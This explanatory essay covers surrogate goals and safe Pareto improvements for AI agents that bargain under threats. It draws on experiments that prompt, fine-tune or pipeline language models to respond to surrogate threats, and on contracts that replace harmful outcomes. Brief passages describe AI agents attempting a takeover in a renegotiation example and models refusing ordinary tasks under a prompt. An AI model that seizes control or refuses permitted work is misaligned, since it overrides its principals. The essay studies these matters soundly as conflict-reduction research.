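A surrogate threat is worth making if the agent concedes often enough, whether or not it minds the surrogate outcome. For example, a rival that threatens to burn $100 wants the firm to leave the market, whatever the agent's reasons for conceding. A surrogate goal is one way to get an agent to concede. DiGiovanni's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a more general approach, in which the principal changes how the agent responds to surrogate threats without changing its preferences.

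### Matching the agent's concessions

The agenda calls this *concession equivalence*. An agent's policy is concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the agent is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat. DiGiovanni writes α for the cost ratio described earlier, which sets the rival's discount for making surrogate threats. If α is 1, the firm's agent responds to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat of $100 of advertisements. If α is 1.25, a threat to burn $80 is enough to get that response.

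The table shows what the rival gains at different ratios. As before, leaving the market is worth $150 to the rival, the agent refuses one threat in five, and the rival always follows through. A default threat earns the rival $100 on average.

| Cost ratio α | Burning that the agent treats like $100 of advertisements | Rival's average gain per surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 1.01 | $99 | $100.20 |
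| 1.25 | $80 | $104 |
| 2 | $50 | $110 |

DiGiovanni argues that such a policy, with α slightly above 1, is a safe Pareto improvement. Once the rival switches, a failed threat hurts the rival slightly less and does the firm no harm. Neither side has a reason to change its demands, except that the rival may ask for very slightly more because failure hurts it less. Both sides therefore do better, whatever they were demanding.

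The agent has to match its responses to surrogate threats with its responses to default threats for every demand, not just on average. Suppose it concedes to four in five default threats when the rival demands $200 but never when the rival demands $400. If the rival makes both demands equally often, the agent concedes 40% of the time. If the agent instead conceded to 40% of surrogate threats regardless of the demand, the average would be the same, but the rival would then demand $400 every time.

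### Nothing to protect and nothing at stake

An agent with a concession-equivalent policy doesn't care about burned money, so it has no reason to campaign against artists who burn banknotes. Nor does it have reason to hire lawyers to stop a rival from burning money after it refuses the rival's threat. It also has no extra goal to delete or to protect with another goal. Like an agent with a dormant surrogate goal, it would still pay up to $160 to prevent a threat, but so would the firm.

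The policy can also make a second set of defences unnecessary. Suppose again that the firm's lawyers add $120 to the cost of preparing hostile advertisements, so the rival loses $20 on average by threatening them. If the agent conceded to threats to burn $100, the rival could profit by making those threats instead. The firm could avoid this by having its agent ignore threats to burn less than $700, since a threat to burn $700 would also cost the rival $20 on average. The firm still has to pay its lawyers to discourage advertisements, but it doesn't need anyone to guard against fires.

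One disadvantage of having nothing at stake is that the agent has less reason to avoid conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda points out that an agent with a surrogate goal has a stake in the threats it faces, so it wouldn't want to provoke them with inflated demands. An agent that merely follows a policy may demand more than it otherwise would, because it knows that the worst result is a harmless fire. The rival would then be worse off than before and might reject the arrangement. To prevent this, the designer has to keep the agent's demands the same as well as its responses.

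The second disadvantage is that the agent may not follow the policy. An agent that works only for the firm and understands the situation will want to refuse once the rival has made the threat, like an updateless agent that reconsiders. A surrogate goal removes this temptation by making the agent care about the burning. Without one, the agent will follow the policy only if it sticks to it despite preferring to break it, or if it doesn't know that the threat is harmless.

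### Four ways to instruct a language model

Oesterheld and colleagues tested four methods of making language models respond to threats to burn money as they respond to ordinary threats. The researchers describe the methods as ways of implementing a surrogate goal, but all four are designed to change only the model's responses, not to give it a lasting concern about burned money.

The simplest method is a single prompt that explains surrogate goals and instructs the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 exactly like a threatener spending $1,000 to harm the user. The prompt also instructs the model to disregard the goal in all other situations, which makes it similar to a dormant surrogate goal. It includes about twenty short examples for the model to learn to distinguish. For instance, "My mail containing $1000 is on fire" is not a threat, and threatening to spend money on ice cream is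 a threat but not a surrogate threat.

The prompt gives no examples of complete responses, because the right response to the same threat can differ between models. A model that gives in to a certain default threat a quarter of the time should also give in to the matching surrogate threat a quarter of the time, and one example can't show that rate.

The second method is fine-tuning. Ideally, the researchers would have calculated how likely a model was to concede to each default threat, then trained it to concede to the surrogate threat with the same probability. But OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only examples of inputs and outputs. A model can also reason its way to a decision in far too many ways for anyone to add up their probabilities. The researchers instead collected sample responses to default threats and trained GPT-3.5 to give the same responses to surrogate threats.

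They compared three sources of training examples: GPT-3.5's own responses, GPT-4's responses to default threats, and responses in which GPT-4 reasoned explicitly about the surrogate goal. GPT-4 could concede to a given threat more or less often than GPT-3.5, so they discarded some of its responses to match GPT-3.5's usual rate. For example, if GPT-3.5 normally concedes two times in ten but GPT-4 concedes five times in ten, they would collect enough GPT-4 responses to keep two concessions and eight refusals.

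GPT-3.5 learned better from its own responses to default threats than from GPT-4's. This is plausible because the aim was to preserve GPT-3.5's usual behaviour, not to improve it. The training responses referred to the default threat even when the model faced a surrogate threat, but the method still worked surprisingly well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the similarity between the two kinds of threat helped.

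The third method splits the task into three steps. In one of the test scenarios, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its business directory. It threatens to burn some of its own money if he refuses. The procedure works as follows:

1. **Detect the threat.** A model decides whether anyone is making a coercive threat, whether the threat is to burn banknotes, and whether the notes belong to the threatener.
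2. **Translate it.** If the model detects a surrogate threat, it rewrites the text so that ScamCo threatens to spend the same amount on spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. It leaves everything else unchanged, including any signs that ScamCo is bluffing.
3. **Respond.** A model receives only the rewritten text, with its usual instructions, and decides whether David should pay.

If the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model in the last step receives the original text.

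The fourth method uses the same procedure, but with a model fine-tuned to do the translation. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 71 pairs of surrogate and default threats and kept 30 pairs for testing.

The translations kept the cost to the threatener the same, so the ratio α was 1. A designer could build a higher ratio into the second step. With an α of 1.25, the translator would turn a threat to burn $80 into a threat to spend $100 on rumours.

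### Why the response needs a fresh context

A language model's *context* is the text it can use when it produces an answer. If a single prompt asked a model to detect, translate and respond in one answer, the explanation of surrogate goals and the original threat would still be in its context when it chose a response. The three-step method starts a new context for each step. If the model detects and translates perfectly, it will respond the same way to default and surrogate threats, because it can't tell the two kinds of threat apart in the last step.

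Oesterheld and colleagues give two reasons why a shared context might affect the response. Language models learn to continue text in the same style, so an explanation of surrogate goals might prompt a response more typical of writing on game theory. The model might also be less willing to give in if it knows that carrying out the threat wouldn't harm the user. A fresh context prevents this because the model doesn't learn that the threat is harmless.

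The model that decides whether David should pay is not told that anyone wants to stop ScamCo from burning money, so it also has no reason to spend resources on preventing this.

This may be harder to maintain with an agent that knows how its principal has set it up. Suppose the firm's agent knows that nine in ten of the advertising threats it sees are translated threats to burn money. It would then expect an advertising threat to do an average of $30 of harm if carried out, instead of $300, and would refuse to pay $200 to avoid it. It would also refuse to pay when the advertising threat was real, since it couldn't tell the real threats from the translated ones. A long-running agent that remembers past disputes could learn that most of the threats are translated by noticing that the threatened advertisements almost never appear.

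The procedure also becomes more complicated when the agent can do more than give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues mention an agent that can write to the police. After translation, David's agent might report a plan to spread rumours when ScamCo has only threatened to burn money. It might also spend David's money on countering the rumours, a new kind of wasted defence. The procedure would then need another step to translate the agent's response into one that suits the threat ScamCo actually made, and there may be no obvious translation.

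The checks also add a running cost, because every ordinary decision needs two model calls instead of one, and every surrogate threat needs three. If an extra call costs one cent and the agent makes 10,000 decisions a year, the firm pays $100 a year for checks that nearly always find nothing. The checks would be worthwhile if the firm faced ten threats a year, since deflecting them would save it $600, but not if it faced only one.

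### The threat scenarios

Oesterheld and colleagues used GPT-4 to write their 101 threat scenarios, then reviewed each one twice by hand and corrected most of them. Besides the default and surrogate threats, every scenario included a pointless threat that should matter to nobody.

One example given to GPT-4 as a guide shows how the three threats correspond. An airline wants Miami International Airport to reduce its landing fees by $30,000. The airline can threaten to cancel a route, which would cost it $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million. The surrogate threat is to burn $100,000, and the pointless threat is to spend $100,000 on cutting up pineapples.

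The pointless threats were a control. A model that gave in to everything would respond the same way to default and surrogate threats, but anyone could extort money from it with a pointless threat, such as one to waste pineapples. In early tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to default ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest this may be because people rarely make pointless threats in the text that models learn from. Someone who threatens to bake nine salty loaves of bread probably has some reason to think the target would mind.

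Other models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. That may be a reasonable strategy, but it makes concession equivalence trivial, because an agent that refuses every threat treats both kinds alike. The researchers therefore wrote more detailed default instructions that told models to give in to effective threats and ignore ineffective ones. This made the models' behaviour varied enough to test the methods, but the results come from models instructed to concede sometimes, which some would not have done on their own.

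The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. If it refused to answer, they tried again up to 20 times. They left out scenarios that still had fewer than 20 answers.

### Measuring how well the responses match

The main measure was how far a model's rate of giving in to surrogate threats differed from its original rate of giving in to default threats. The researchers squared the difference for each scenario and took the average. Squaring keeps opposite errors from cancelling out. Suppose a model originally always gave in to one threat and never gave in to another, and now gives in to the surrogate version of each half the time. Its average rate hasn't changed, but its rate for each threat is wrong by 50 percentage points.

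With only 20 samples, chance alone can make two identical rates look different. Suppose a model gives in exactly half the time to both threats. The variance of each observed rate is 0.25/20 = 0.0125, so the squared difference between the two rates would average 0.025. Taking the square root would suggest a difference of about 16 percentage points when there is none. Oesterheld and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the estimated variances:

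(X̄ − Ȳ)² − s²_X/n − s²_Y/n

Here X̄ and Ȳ are the two observed rates, s²_X and s²_Y are the sample variances of the individual responses, and *n* is the number of responses to each threat. The correction makes the estimate right on average, although the estimate can be negative when the rates are nearly equal.

### What the models did when nobody made a threat

The closest thing to a direct test of protective spending used the 1,216 scenarios mentioned earlier in which nobody was making a threat. In 950 of them, money was at risk of burning by accident, and in the other 266, somebody planned to burn it deliberately. Of the deliberate cases, 72% involved performance art. The model had to choose between preventing the burning and ignoring it.

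The table compares the methods. The percentages are Oesterheld and colleagues' rough conversions from squared differences. A few large changes can produce the same squared difference as many small ones, so the last column shows how many scenarios the model would have to completely reverse its choice in, with no change elsewhere, to give the same figure.

| Method | Approximate change in the probability of a choice | Equivalent number of complete reversals |
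|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model | Up to 3 |
| Simple prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | A little over 5 points | A little over 3 |
| Fine-tuned models, also given the simple prompt | About 9 points | About 10 |
| Simple prompt, answering at once | Over 10 points | Over 12 |

The three-step method changed behaviour least, as expected, because a model that detects no surrogate threat responds to the original text with its usual instructions. Any real change must therefore come from false alarms in the first step. The standard deviation was about as large as the change itself, so the true change may be close to zero for some models.

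How much a 5-point change matters depends on how often the agent has a chance to waste money. Suppose the firm's agent has ten opportunities a year to spend $100 on saving money from a fire, with no benefit to the firm. If the whole 5-point change went towards preventing fires, the agent would waste an average of $50 a year, nearly as much as the $60 the firm saves when it deflects one threat. A 10-point change would waste $100 a year. Most firms would have such opportunities much less often, but if the surrogate outcome came up regularly in business, even a small change in behaviour could be expensive.

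The experiment counted changes in either direction and recorded no sums of money, so it can't show how much the models would waste. Some of the choices to save money may have been sensible anyway, because the fire could have had other bad consequences.

The results are also weak evidence about an agent that actually cares about burned money even when there is no threat. The simple prompt told the models to ignore the surrogate goal unless someone was making a threat, and their behaviour still changed. The figures therefore measure how much an instruction about threats affects other decisions. An agent with a permanent surrogate goal would have a reason to prevent fires, so its behaviour would probably change more.

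The scenarios without threats cover only spending to prevent violations that nobody intends as a threat. They don't test whether an agent would lobby against possible extortionists, hide its surrogate goal or look for countermeasures after a threat. The threat scenarios don't test these responses either, because the models could only give in or refuse, and each scenario ended after one decision.

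### What happened when someone did make a threat

Fine-tuning produced the closest match between responses to surrogate threats and the model's original responses to default threats. The three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models tested, but the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5 was also a poor test of the three-step method. It often refused to translate surrogate threats, perhaps because this meant writing a threat to harm someone. It gave usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. A firm using GPT-3.5 this way would need another way to respond when the translation failed.

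Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to default threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt changed them considerably. Such changes matter when a rival doesn't know about the surrogate goal and keeps threatening to run advertisements. The firm loses money if its agent has become more willing to concede, and the rival may run the advertisements more often if the agent has become less willing.

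The fine-tuned models and those using the three-step method generally did not become more likely to give in to pointless threats. The simple prompt's effect varied by model. An agent that was more likely to give in to pointless threats could cost its principal more than protective spending would, because anyone could extort money from it without threatening anything it was supposed to care about.

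The translation step may have been easier than it would be in practice. Before any threat is made, the restaurant scenario mentions that ScamCo could spread damaging rumours and roughly what they would cost, so the translator only has to combine these details into a threat. A real rival that threatens to burn money may give no sign of what it would otherwise have done, and the translator would have to guess. If the translator chose a threat that was too frightening, the agent would concede more often than it should.

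### Side effects on other abilities

A surrogate goal could also cost a principal money by making the agent worse at its ordinary work. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the models on samples from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and MATH (competition mathematics problems), and on all 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on the scores.

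The simple prompt substantially lowered some scores, such as Claude 3 Opus's, but did not affect those of GPT-4, a model of similar ability. A brief look at Claude's answers suggested that this was mostly because it refused more questions. A firm whose agent refused ordinary tasks could lose far more business than it saved by deflecting the occasional threat. Because the two models responded so differently, a firm would have to test its own agent to find out whether the prompt causes such refusals.

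They also checked whether the interventions made models less truthful or changed the views they expressed. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, only the simple prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models. In the second test, models said whether they agreed with statements associated with certain personality traits, such as a desire for power. The interventions had little or no effect on their answers, but this evidence is limited because the comparison used only the 197 of about 2,200 statements that every combination of model and method answered. The simple prompt made GPT-4 refuse to answer much more often.

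### Whether the results apply to newer models

Oesterheld and colleagues published these results in April 2026 but did the fine-tuning in April 2024, and the models they tested are now old. Newer models may be better at detecting and translating surrogate threats. They may also infer more readily that burning money doesn't harm the user, which would make a single prompt less reliable and a fresh context more useful.

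Newer models may not all respond to threats in similar ways. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 standard games and found that GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Cooperating in a game is different from giving in to a threat, but the wide range suggests that a firm should measure its own agent's default behaviour before trying to match it. The three-step method has an advantage here because it uses whatever response the current model would normally give. A fine-tuned model is trained to reproduce a particular set of responses, so the firm would have to repeat the training whenever it changed models.

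Nobody seems to have published a replication on newer models. The nearest follow-up is *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a guide to testing whether models behave or reason in ways that could rule out safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda lists the failures the Center wants to look for, including hasty commitments, misunderstandings of the concept and overconfidence about unsettled questions. It also reports, from informal experience, that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. This is another reason to prefer a method that doesn't require the model responding to the threat to understand the idea.

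Spending to protect a surrogate goal isn't on the list. To measure it, researchers could give an agent a budget and several weeks of simulated business, including some accidental fires and some threats to burn money. They could compare its spending on lawyers, lobbying and fire prevention with and without the surrogate goal. Running the test with a permanent goal, a simple prompt and the three-step method would show how much of the spending comes from caring about the surrogate outcome and how much from misunderstanding an instruction.

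## Replacing harmful outcomes instead of changing goals

The three-step method changes what a representative sees before it responds to a threat. An action override is an agreement between the principals to replace a harmful joint outcome with a milder one, and it takes effect after the representative has responded. The override seems to offer the benefit of a surrogate goal without giving an agent anything new to protect.

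### The same robbery under two agreements

Suppose a robber (the threatener) threatens a traveller (the target) with a gun, and each side acts through a representative. The threatener's representative either bluffs or commits to shooting if the target refuses. In each cell, the first number is the target's payoff and the second is the threatener's.

| | Threatener commits to shooting | Threatener bluffs |
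|---|---|---|
| Target refuses | −100, −20 | 0, −3 |
| Target gives in | −10, 10 | −10, 7 |

The target should give in to a real threat and refuse a bluff, but it can't tell which it faces. If it refuses and the threatener has committed to shooting, the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 20. If the threatener fired a water gun instead, each would lose only 1.

The principals could arrange this by changing their representatives' goals, so that their threats involve only water guns and they treat a soaking as a loss of 100 for one and 20 for the other. With an override, the representatives keep their ordinary preferences and still make and respond to threats involving real guns. But their principals have signed a contract under which, if the threatener has committed to shooting and the target refuses, the threatener uses a water gun.

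The agreements differ most in what the representatives do between robberies. A representative that thinks a soaking costs 100 would pay up to 100 to prevent one that was sure to happen, although the soaking would cost its principal only 1. Under the override, nobody thinks a soaking costs more than 1. A ban on water guns would even be bad for the target, because the contract could no longer replace shootings with soakings.

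The target's representative is still afraid of real guns, so it keeps buying bulletproof vests and avoiding dangerous roads. Some of this spending prevents shootings that the contract would have prevented anyway. But the representative spent the same amount before the contract existed, so the contract doesn't increase its spending. Because it keeps up these defences, threats also remain as hard to make as before.

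An override can also apply to only one outcome. In one equilibrium of this game, the target refuses 15% of the time and the threatener commits itself 10% of the time, so 1.5% of threats end in a shooting. Replacing only the shootings improves the target's average payoff from −10 to −8.5 and the threatener's from 5.5 to 5.8. If the two sides used water guns in every outcome, bluffing would no longer lower the threatener's payoff by 3, and its average payoff would rise to about 8.5. Threats would then be about 50% more profitable, so the target could expect more of them.

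### Why the representatives should choose as before

When principals change their representatives' goals, they need some reason to think the representatives will bargain as they would have with their original goals. The two assumptions Oesterheld and Conitzer make about the desert dispute provide one.

Going to the desert unarmed is *strictly dominated*, meaning that another action does better whatever the opponent does. Deleting such actions shouldn't change how the commissions play, and it leaves each with two options, demanding the desert with an army or yielding.

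The other assumption is that representatives play *isomorphic* games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if the actions in one can be paired with the actions in the other so that

u(a) = λ·u′(Φ(a)) + c

for every outcome *a* and every player. Here Φ is the pairing, λ is a positive number and *c* is any constant, and each player can have its own λ and *c*. Doubling all of one country's payoffs and adding 5, for instance, gives it no reason to act differently. The unarmed game, with its false value of −3 for a clash, has exactly the same payoffs as the armed one, so it meets this condition with λ = 1 and *c* = 0.

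*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) restates the two assumptions and describes them as plausible in many settings. They are less likely to hold for representatives that respond to how a game is described as well as to its payoffs. For example, the language models that Oesterheld and colleagues only prompted to adopt a surrogate goal responded differently to threats that should have been equivalent.

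The robbery example also needs a separate assumption that the threatener would have used a real gun. Water-gun threats are not strictly dominated, because the threatener gets 0 if the target ignores a water gun, but −3 if the target ignores a bluff with a real gun. The theory compares ways of conducting a dispute, but doesn't settle whether the threatener would start one.

Overrides need less theory because the representatives play the original game. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study principals that can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and commit to doing something else. If all the players can do this, an SPI exists and is easy to find whenever at least one outcome that remains after removing dominated actions could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. When principals change their representatives' goals instead,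 Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an SPI exists is NP-complete under their assumptions, so no known method is fast for every large game.

The difficulty is revealing the default, which is what a player would otherwise have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of a player that everyone knows will follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. Most negotiators don't have such a public source for their decisions, and their claims about what they would have done may be bargaining tactics.

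### Playing for tokens

A *token game* avoids the need to know what anyone would have done. The players agree what they will do in the real world for each combination of symbolic actions. They then choose their symbolic actions, for example by writing them on pieces of paper and turning the papers over together.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with two countries that dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each country can claim either the disputed part or the whole seaway, which includes some of the other's territory, and can make its claim by sending its navy or by announcing it. Whatever the other country does, a country does better by announcing a claim to the disputed part than by claiming the whole seaway in either way. By default, then, both claim only the disputed part and just have to decide whether to send their navies.

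If one sends its navy and the other doesn't, the one that sends it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each may expect to get the 5, or claim to expect it. They can't settle on a single outcome that satisfies both, because no outcome gives them more than 7 in total. But they can agree to a token game in which every payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2.

| What they would have done | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | How the countries produce the token payoffs |
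|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20% chance of sharing the disputed part, 40% chance for each country of taking the larger prize |
| The first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Two-thirds chance that the first takes the larger prize, one-third chance that the second does |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Even chance of sharing the disputed part or fighting over it |

The "larger prize" is the result when both countries claim the whole seaway but only one sends its navy. It is worth 8 to that country and −1 to the other. This total of 7 is larger than the 5 available when they contest only the disputed part, and the surplus pays for much of the improvement. (The paper's own table lists −5.5 for the clash, but the formula gives −4, which an even chance of sharing or fighting produces.)

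The token game has the same structure as the original, so the countries should play it the same way, and no combination of choices leaves either of them worse off. They bargain in their own interests throughout. Nobody has to give an agent a false utility function or prove to outsiders that it has one. An observer can check afterwards whether the countries did what the tokens required.

But because the countries care about the real payoffs, a clash in the token game has to harm them. In the symmetric equilibrium of the original game, each country sends its navy 23% of the time and they fight about 5% of the time. The token game halves how often they fight and raises each country's average payoff from about 1.5 to 2.9, but it cannot abolish war as the two parliaments did with their false −3. Because the countries keep their original goals, they don't have to use resources to protect changed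 ones, but one drawback is that they sometimes carry out a harmful outcome on purpose.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld later add ways for a clash to lower both sides' payoffs without a fight. The countries could share the disputed part, worth 2 to each, and then each burn 6 units of their own wealth, bringing each payoff down to −4. They could also give the wealth to someone else instead of burning it. In the paper's example, two players in a game of Chicken get −9 each if both dare, while every other outcome gives them a total of 6. They agree always to carry out one of the better outcomes. If their tokens show that both dared, they together pay 24 to an outsider, which leaves each with the same −9.

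The outsider buys the right to this payment before the game. If each player dares one time in six, the payment has an expected value of 24/36, or two thirds of a unit, and the players can share that price regardless of the outcome. Nobody crashes and the money isn't wasted. However, the buyer profits when both players dare, so the scheme works only if the buyer can't influence them. The players must also not learn the price before they choose, since they could infer from it how likely the buyer thought a clash was.

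### Renegotiating after talks fail

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* puts the override inside the agents' own strategies. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. A *renegotiation program* has two parts, a default program and a rule that proposes improvements on bad outcomes. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other players have also submitted renegotiation programs. If they haven't, it follows its default.
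2. If they have, it works out what would happen if everyone followed their defaults.
3. It compares the players' proposals for improving on that outcome. If all of them propose the same improvement, it plays its part in it. Otherwise, it follows its default.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it gets less. These demands add up to 130%, so by default the device goes off. With renegotiation programs, both agents make the same demands but also propose that, if the talks fail, each will attempt a takeover without using doomsday devices. They still fight, but both prefer this to the device going off.

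Neither program has a new goal to protect, but the agents have to make matching proposals. If one proposed a takeover attempt without doomsday devices and the other proposed a coin toss, step 3 would return them to the doomsday device. The players can therefore disagree about which improvement to adopt, just as they disagreed about the original demands.

The Center also describes *simulated conflict*, in which the parties bargain as usual but, if bargaining fails, simulate a war and honour the result. It lists single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent. A simulation preserves the parties' bargaining positions better than a coin toss, because the side more likely to win a real war is also more likely to win the simulated one. Both sides have to agree on a model of the war to build the simulation, so a country with a secret weapon must either reveal it or accept a simulation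 that underestimates its strength.

### How often these agreements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs to find out how often each kind of agreement is available. Each player had between three and nine actions. The last column of the table leaves out games in which only one player could gain.

| What the players can agree to | Games with an SPI | Games in which both players can gain |
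|---|---|---|
| A single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Changing their representatives' goals | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| A token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| A token game with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| A token game with payments between players | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Payments make by far the largest difference, because they let the players choose the outcome with the highest total value and then divide that value to match the token payoffs. But in about 71% of the games where this works, only one player gains, so the other has no reason to object but also no reason to spend time negotiating.

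Payments also give the players more to argue about. Where both could gain from a token game with payments, they had the same favourite version in only 37% of cases, compared with 97% for changed goals. Changed goals work in fewer games, but they seldom lead to a second dispute about how to share the benefit.

The 6.4% figure comes from games with random payoffs, so it doesn't measure the chance that a surrogate goal would work in a real dispute. Changing representatives' goals helps only if the game already contains a milder copy of the original conflict, and random payoffs rarely produce one. Someone who wants to deflect a threat can look for such a copy or create one, as the firm did by choosing the burning of money. The experiments also left out overrides based on revealed defaults, which need only one remaining outcome that the players could improve on. The usefulness of these overrides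 depends much less on the payoffs than on whether the parties can make and keep the agreement.

### Getting the other side to sign

A firm can adopt a surrogate goal on its own, and its rivals then decide whether to threaten that goal. An override usually constrains the party that would carry out the threat, so the firm needs that party's agreement before the dispute begins.

Suppose that in the advertising dispute, the contract requires the rival to burn $100 whenever it would otherwise have run $100 of advertisements after a refusal. The firm saves an average of $60 per threat and the rival saves nothing, so the rival may ask to be paid for signing. The firm could pay by dropping the requirement to burn money, but the rival's average gain per threat would then rise from $100 to $120, encouraging it to make more threats.

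The contract could instead require the rival to pay the $100 to the firm. The rival would be no worse off than if it had bought advertisements, and the firm's saving would rise to $80 per threat. The firm could offer part of that saving as a signing fee that doesn't depend on how many threats the rival makes. An override leaves the agent's attitude to money unchanged, whereas a surrogate goal would work here only if the agent disliked receiving the money, which might lead it to turn away paying customers.

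Some threateners will never sign an agreement to replace harmful outcomes. A firm can't make a contract with an extortionist it doesn't yet know about, and courts are unlikely to enforce an agreement about how to carry out blackmail. Rivals that agree on how to treat each other may also face problems under competition law.

One side can sometimes replace a harmful outcome without the other side's agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. The first has an incentive to steal it, so the second guards it closely, which slows both of them down. The first robot's owner can commit it to using the resource honestly while choosing between projects as it would if it were stealing. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource, and both owners do better. This works because the first owner controls the behaviour that causes the problem, whereas the target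 of a threat usually has no such control.

### Enforcing the agreement

Whether anyone wants to break an override depends on the outcome it substitutes for the original. The robber would lose 1 by firing a water gun and 20 by firing a real one, so once the target has refused, the robber prefers to keep to the contract.

The loser of a simulated war may be tempted to fight a real one. Suppose it has to give up territory worth 50, and believes that a real war would cost it 20 and give it an even chance of keeping the territory. Fighting is then worth 25 − 20 = 5 more to it than honouring the result. If its estimate stayed the same, a deposit of more than 5, held by a third party, would remove the temptation. If the loser concluded from the simulation that its real chance was 80%, the deposit would have to be more than 20.

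The agreement must also specify which outcomes it covers. A contract that mentions "negative advertisements" may not cover a critical report that the rival pays a consultant to write. If it covers all unfavourable publicity, it may force the rival to burn money instead of running an honest advertisement that compares prices. That would leave the rival worse off, so the contract would no longer be a Pareto improvement. Dormant surrogate goals have the same problem, since they also require a way to distinguish threats from ordinary business.

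An override can work only if someone learns what the representatives have chosen before they act on it. A court could require a rival to submit its advertisements a week before publication, but a computer system that retaliates within a second leaves no time for a person to intervene. In that case, the override has to be built into the system, and the other side has to be able to check that it is there.

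When an override fails to cover an outcome, the parties are usually no worse off than they would have been without it. For example, the rival publishes the report and the firm suffers the damage it would have suffered anyway. But a badly weighted surrogate goal can make the firm easier to extort.

### A representative that knows about the override

That safety disappears if the representatives rely on the override when they bargain. If the target's representative knows it faces only a water gun, it loses at most 1 by refusing and 10 by giving in, so it always refuses. Threats are then worthless to the threatener, so it has no reason to sign the contract. If it has already signed, it has a reason to look for a threat the contract doesn't cover.

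Even partial confidence in the override can change the result. Suppose the firm's agent thinks there is a chance *s* that the override will spare the firm the $300 of damage from the advertisements. Refusing a rival that is certain to follow through then costs an average of 300(1 − *s*) dollars. Once *s* is above one third, this is less than the $200 cost of leaving the market, and the agent never gives in. An override that everyone thought only moderately reliable would thus change how the agent bargains while still leaving the firm exposed to some of the advertisements. Principals may adjust similarly by choosing more aggressive representatives, which affects whether other parties will join an SPI.

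One remedy is to keep the representative from learning about the override, but this is hard if it remembers earlier disputes, as with translated threats.

Another option is to make the representative care about the outcome that the override replaced. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the countries could base their representatives' commissions on the payoffs in the substitute game. A lawyer paid this way might understand that burned money doesn't hurt the firm, but would still lose part of the fee if the rival burned it, and so would bargain as though the threat were real.

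However, this also gives the lawyer something to protect. Suppose the fee falls by $3 if the rival burns the money. The lawyer would spend at most $3 of their own money to prevent this, but might spend hundreds of dollars of the firm's money if they controlled its budget. The firm can limit the waste by giving the lawyer a small budget and no work outside the dispute. Such limits are easier to impose on a lawyer hired for one negotiation than on an AI agent that manages the whole business.

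The Center on Long-Term Risk raises a related problem with programs that renegotiate. An algorithm in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* offers a fallback outcome to any counterpart willing to use a certain kind of renegotiation, even one that bargains harder because of the offer. The Center thinks that limiting the offer to counterparts that don't bargain harder because of it would fix this, but hasn't confirmed this formally. To apply that condition, a program must verify how its counterpart would have bargained without the offer, which is harder to check than how it actually bargained.

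### Comparing the bills

Replacing outcomes adds the expense of obtaining consent and drafting a separate contract for each rival, whereas a firm can announce one surrogate goal to everyone. The firm must prove that the contract will hold, instead of proving that its agent has the surrogate goal. If the representative doesn't know about the override, protective spending disappears, but so does the saving on ordinary defences, because the agent still defends its original goal.

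The earlier example of a firm that faces one threat a year shows how much this matters. Let *C* be the yearly cost of negotiating, checking and enforcing the override, and suppose that the override doesn't change how the agent bargains.

| | Surrogate goal | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | +60 | +60 |
| Original defence saved | +30 | 0 |
| Protective spending | −35 | 0 |
| Extra concessions | −4 | 0 |
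| Upkeep of the surrogate goal | −10 | 0 |
| Cost of the override | 0 | −*C* |
| Net benefit per year | +41 | 60 − *C* |

The override saves the $35 the agent would have spent protecting its surrogate goal, but the firm must keep paying $30 for its old defences, so the net saving on defence is $5. Savings on concessions and upkeep bring the total to $19 a year, so the override is the better choice if it costs less than that. If the same number of threats came from five different rivals, the firm would need five contracts, and each would have to cost less than $3.80 a year.

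## What the costs mean for competition, adoption and cooperative AI

An agent can't invest money that it has spent protecting its surrogate goal, so a small loss each period can grow into a large disadvantage. Suppose two agents start with equal resources and earn the same return, but one spends 2% of its resources on protection each period. After 20 periods, that agent has about 67% (0.98²⁰) as much as the other.

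| Resources lost per period | Share of the rival's resources after 20 periods | After 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 61% |
| 2% | 67% | 13% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |

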